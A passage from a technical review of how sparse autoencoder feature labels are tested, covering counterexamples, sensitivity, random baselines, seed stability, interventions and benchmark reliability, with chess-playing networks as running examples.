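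*DECODE* (2026), which is about diagnosing failures of this kind, points out that there is no list of correct labels to compare with. Researchers typically inspect only about a hundred features by hand, out of 16,384 or more. Games solve part of this problem because a program can compute whether a king is in check, though it still can't look up whether a feature stands for check.

### A queen near the king

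A label can name the wrong one of two facts that usually occur together. For example, the invented check feature could respond to an opponent's queen within two squares of the king, whether or not the queen gives check, and still be active in 2,000 out of a million positions. A queen that close usually gives check, unless it is a knight's move away or another piece is in between.

The labeller again writes "the player to move is in check". The label fits 44 of 50 active positions, and only 2 of 50 random inactive positions contain a check. The detection score is therefore

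$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{44}{50} + \frac{48}{50}\right) = 92\%$$

Next, a program collects 50 positions for each combination of the two facts and counts how often the feature is active:

| | Queen near the king | No queen near the king |
|---|---|---|
| Check | 47 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| No check | 45 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

In the 100 positions with a queen near the king, the check label is correct for 47 positions where the king is in check and 5 where it is not. This 52% accuracy is about the same as guessing. The label "an opponent's queen is near the king" is correct in 192 of all 200 positions, or 96%.

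Positions with a nearby queen and no check are the most important to test. Testing only checks without a nearby queen would show that the first label is too broad, but the labeller might then choose "check from a nearby queen", which is also wrong. With these numbers, only about 270 of the million positions have a nearby queen and no check, so a random sample of 50 would almost never include one.

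### Matched counterexamples

In the example, someone had to suspect the queen. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids the need for such a guess by using the remedy EleutherAI suggested. It tests each label against up to 50 random passages in which the feature is inactive and, separately, against up to 50 in which the feature is inactive but one with a similar direction is active. Two language models write the labels and each tests the other's, so one model's misunderstanding is less likely to go unnoticed.

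In Leela, similar directions may not reliably indicate related features, since Poupart's clusters did not appear in the feature directions. Features that are often active on the same squares might be better counterexamples.

In chess, a program can also test a label more directly by taking a position that activates the feature, moving the queen to a square where it no longer gives check, and running the network again. This is simple for a network that takes a board as input, but Chess-GPT needs a game record that leads to the new position, and some facts cannot be separated in any legal record. Kutasov and Steinberg had to break the rules of notation to separate a check from the "+" that marks it.

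Matched counterexamples can reveal only the confusions that a person or program includes in the test. A label that passes when the test varies the queens may still fail on a fact that the test left unchanged.

### Trying to break a label

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where labels fail. For each model and layer, they started with the 100 features whose activity differed most between written-out reasoning and ordinary web text. Earlier studies had called such features "reasoning features".

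The first test was to insert a few of the words that most activate a feature into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45% to 90% of the features, counting small effects. In the 14 main combinations, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect.

Gemini 3 Pro then examined 248 of the features that had passed. For each one, it guessed what the feature detects and wrote two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that should activate the feature above half its previous maximum. The other was a paraphrase of real reasoning that should leave the feature almost inactive. The model had up to ten rounds and could stop after three successes of each kind. None of the 248 qualified as a reasoning feature.

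The first test is strong evidence against the original labels, because a few words should not be enough to activate a feature for reasoning. The second is harder to interpret, because ten rounds of searching may turn up exceptions to almost any label, including a good one with a few errors. One could measure this by running the same search on features with well-tested labels and counting how many of those labels it rejects.

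Ma and colleagues also suggest why an autoencoder might prefer a superficial cue. In their simplified model, a behaviour always comes with one fixed cue and also varies along $m$ other directions. The sparsity penalty sets any component smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. If $b$ is the overall size of the variation, the share of it that the features keep is on average at most

$$\frac{2\varphi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

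where $\varphi$ is the density of the normal distribution. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the limit is 48% for 16 directions and 1.4% for 100. The cue lies along a single direction, so it survives much more easily.

Attacks on the king take many forms in chess, but many of them include a queen near the king. By this argument, an autoencoder could keep a feature for the queen and lose most of the rest. However, the model behind the argument gives the autoencoder exactly one feature per direction, and a real autoencoder could also learn features for common types of attack.

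A label is easier to falsify in games when code can check it. In Ma and colleagues' study, by contrast, a language model has to write text that contains no reasoning, and someone could dispute whether it succeeded.

### Does the feature respond to new examples?

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested whether features activate on new text similar to text that already activates them. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature and asked for ten more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. This method uses no label, so a badly worded label can't lower the score.

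Most features in a million-feature autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B scored well on sensitivity. But of 1,347 features with automated label scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Sensitivity was measured on only ten passages per feature, so a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or lower about 3% of the time. Chance may therefore explain some of the 82 low scores, but it can't explain the 23 lowest.

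The new passages seem to be fair tests. People who did not know where each passage came from rated 79% of those that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features qualified for the study, which is a bigger limitation. The rest were too rare or often stopped responding when Tian and colleagues shortened their examples.

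Larger autoencoders were less sensitive, with average sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.94 at 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 at a million. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one activates instead. For example, a feature for mathematics may not activate on algebra if algebra has its own feature.

When a label is written as code, researchers can measure recall on every position that fits it, which is usually simpler than generating examples. But low recall can mean either that the label is too broad or that the feature is unreliable. Either could be true of Leela's feature for the square a piece will leave. To find out which, a program could take the positions that activate the feature, change pieces that should not matter, and keep only the altered positions where Leela's top move stays the same. If the feature stayed active in these,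 it would be a reliable detector of something narrower than its label.

### Untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder, then scored the labels by fuzzing. The trained and random versions of the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, had similar scores, but the gap was wider in small models. A control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared scored close to chance.

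The labels for a random network's features can be correct, because text has a lot of structure and a random network may preserve it. For example, a feature for one particular word can appear without training the network, and it is easy to label. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The random-network test therefore identifies features that training did not create, but it doesn't identify wrong labels.

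Heap and colleagues note that the chess results were different, since Karvonen and colleagues' autoencoders did much better on the trained network than on a random one. They suggest that useful chess concepts need not be as rare as individual concepts are in language. The form of the input probably matters too. Chess-GPT receives a list of moves and has to compute where the pieces are, which a random network can hardly do.

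Leela and Maia receive the board itself as input, so even a version of Leela with random weights could pass on "there is an opponent's knight on this square" almost unchanged. The perfect precision and recall of Leela's knight feature are therefore weak evidence of what Leela learned. Detecting a "square where the queen gives checkmate" takes more computation, so a random network would be less likely to produce a feature that fits that label.

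### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. One version had random feature directions that stayed fixed during training. Another had a random encoder, which largely fixed what would activate each feature. In a third, called soft-frozen, each direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

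Korznikov and colleagues report that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders. On automated labelling, the baselines scored 0.87 and the trained autoencoders scored 0.90. When a single feature had to identify a concept, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained autoencoders scored 0.72. When the researchers edited facts by changing features, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoders scored 0.72.

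"Random" is a misleading description of the soft-frozen version, which produced many of the closest matches. Its directions still have plenty of room to learn. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can turn by 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in a space of Gemma 2 2B's size typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

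The versions with fully fixed parts did worse on most measures. They recovered about 60% of the variance, against 85% for a trained autoencoder. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on automated labelling. But on single-feature tests, fixed random directions sometimes equalled the trained autoencoder's score of 0.70. These autoencoders have over 73,000 features, so a search for the one that best matches a concept may succeed partly by luck. Coverage in Chess-GPT also relies on the best match among thousands of features.

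Korznikov and colleagues' labelling test compared active passages with random inactive ones, as Delphi does. Harder counterexamples, which they did not use, might separate the trained features from the baselines.

Another test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while reproducing 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. In chess, autoencoders with this bias would learn good features for everyday piece positions and poor ones for rare tactics.

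Board reconstruction would be a good way to compare trained and partly random autoencoders in games, because it already separates good autoencoders from poor ones on Othello-GPT.

### Training again with a new seed

An autoencoder's features depend partly on the random numbers its training starts from, which are set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features.

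Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 that differed only in the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but most features reappeared in either almost all of them or almost none. This average is higher than in Paulo and Belrose's study, possibly because the autoencoders were much smaller, with 16,384 features, or because the language model was different.

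Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones. Their labels also described more superficial patterns, and 38.9% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3% of the labels for stable features. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even with four unstable features removed for every stable one to allow for their rarity.

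Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different runs lie in much the same region of the activation space, but each run divides that region differently. An unstable feature is therefore not necessarily pure noise. Its label may be accurate, but it describes one of several possible divisions, so a taxonomy's count of "knight features" could change with the seed.

Retraining the autoencoder with new random seeds can't correct a label that rests on a regularity in the data. The "+" appears together with the check in all normal chess records, so a feature could reappear in every run and get the wrong label each time.

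Seed tests should take little compute for games because the networks are small. Programs could also compare runs by their labels, for example by checking whether each run has a precise feature for "white knight on f3".

### Interventions and their controls

None of the tests so far shows whether a feature affects the network's output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that activations recorded on ordinary inputs are generally not enough to determine this.

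Suppose two numbers in a chess network's activations represent a check ($c$) and a nearby queen ($q$), and they are equal in every recorded position. The network's score for moving the king could be $c$, $q$ or $2c - q$. Correlations in the recorded games can't distinguish these formulas, because all three give the same result in every position. Subtracting 1 from $q$ alone would distinguish them, because the score would change by 0, −1 or +1 respectively.

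Researchers who have the network's weights can measure the effect directly or estimate it from the gradient, which gives the change in output for a small change in each activation. If $\Delta$ is the change an intervention makes to the activations $H$, and $F$ is the output, the estimated average effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top} \nabla F(H)\right]$$

In four pairings of language models and autoencoders, this estimate gave the right direction for 91–97% of ablations that had any effect, compared with 17–35% for estimates from a linear probe. The probe probably did worse than chance because it used only the last token and predicted no change for features that were inactive there.

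Guo and colleagues also give an example in which Gemma 2 9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They selected this example afterwards, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

An intervention also needs a control that disturbs the activations as much as the intervention does, such as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's random directions. The random features in the Maia-2 study probably did not disturb the activations by an equal amount.

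Another control measures side effects. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) defines ablation specificity as the effect on the intended target divided by the average effect on everything else. A value near 1 means the ablation did only general damage. For Leela, one could ablate the "own pawn" feature on g2 and compare how much a probe's readings change for g2 and for other squares.

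Even noticing general damage can be difficult in language models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that standard checks for repetitive text detected no breakdown in some cases where vocabulary variety had fallen to a third of its normal level. The share of illegal moves is a simple warning sign for a chess model that writes its own moves.

One successful intervention is weak support for a label. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated well-known steering experiments on Llama 3.1 and found that the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. Games make it easy to repeat an intervention in thousands of positions, but Lin and colleagues' detailed tests on Leela all use a single position.

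### Are the benchmarks reliable?

Researchers often choose an autoencoder by its benchmark scores before they label anything. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the most widely used collection of tests, and found that two of its measures failed. One checks whether removing features can correct a classifier that relies on a misleading cue, and the other checks whether removing the features for one category leaves other categories unaffected. With 500 features removed, both scores fell during training, as if the autoencoders were getting worse.

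The automated labelling score was more stable. Five runs on the same autoencoder averaged 0.839, and Chanin calculates that a difference of 0.016 between two single runs would be reliable. If Korznikov and colleagues' scores are about as noisy, the 0.03 gap they found between trained autoencoders and baselines is real but small.

Even a stable score may not distinguish good autoencoders from slightly better ones. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each. The differences between variants clearly exceeded the noise from seeds and other sources on only seven of 34 measures. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, and none of the seven is the labelling score.

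Chanin also used artificial data with known features to check some of the measures, but couldn't do this for automated labelling because the data contained no language. Board games could make this check possible. Researchers could take features with accurate coded labels, give a language model scorer both those labels and slightly wrong ones, and see whether the correct labels score higher.

### Better selection improves steering

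The AxBench benchmark found that simple methods steer language models better than sparse autoencoder features do. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly defend sparse autoencoders, arguing that the features AxBench tested were badly chosen and labelled.

Instead of asking a language model for labels, they used the tags that people give to posts on the Stack Exchange websites, such as "baseball". They matched tags to features in Gemma 2 9B with a calibrated F1 score:

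$$F_1^{c} = \frac{2r}{1 + r + \frac{1 - \pi_0}{\pi_0} f}$$

Here $r$ is recall, $f$ is the share of posts without the tag that activate the feature, and $\pi_0$ is an assumed frequency for the tag. Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.1%, which heavily penalises false alarms. Even a feature that is active in every post with the tag and in only 1% of the others would score 0.17. Balanced samples like Zhang's penalise false alarms only lightly.

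They kept the 50 best matches from each website, after excluding rare tags and features with very low output scores. With tags from several of the websites, steering came close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but steering was still worse than asking for the topic in the prompt. Dropping the output-score requirement made only a modest difference, so matching by activation alone found many features with the expected effect.

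This is compatible with Guo and colleagues' proof that activations do not guarantee an effect, since the two can still agree. Jørgensen and Hansen also selected the best-matching features and chose a separate strength for each one. Their result shows that some features have accurate labels and useful effects, but not that a typical feature does.

The method should transfer well to games, since it closely resembles Karvonen and colleagues' search for features that match a list of board facts. A chess version could pick the feature with the highest calibrated F1 for each fact, tune the feature's strength on one set of positions and test its effect on another.

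### Tests used in the game studies

The table covers the main studies that labelled, grouped or edited features for game-playing models. A dash means the study doesn't report that test. There is no column for tests with partly random autoencoders because none of these studies reports one. Interventions are fairly common, but only one study compares features with those of an untrained network, and only one separates two facts that normally occur together.

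| Study | Recall or sensitivity | Matched counterexamples | Untrained network | New seeds | Intervention | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues (Diplomacy) | — | — | — | — | Prompt only | — |
| Karvonen and colleagues (Chess-GPT, Othello-GPT) | Yes | — | Yes | — | — | — |
| Kutasov and Steinberg (Chess-GPT) | — | Yes | — | — | Yes | — |
| Davis and colleagues (chess language model) | — | — | — | — | Yes | For probe edits |
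| Zhang (Othello) | In balanced samples | — | — | — | Yes | Unrelated features, in some tests |
| Du, Hong and colleagues (Othello) | AUROC only | — | — | Two runs | — | — |
| Poupart (Leela) | — | — | — | — | Yes | — |
| Lin and colleagues (Leela) | Yes | — | — | — | Yes | — |
| Monroe and colleagues (Maia-3) | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| *Playing Dumb* (Maia-2) | AUROC only | — | — | — | Yes | Yes, but not matched in size |
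| Tan and colleagues (Game of Hidden Rules) | For groups of features | — | — | — | — | — |
| DuPlessie (Ms. Pacman) | — | — | — | — | — | — |
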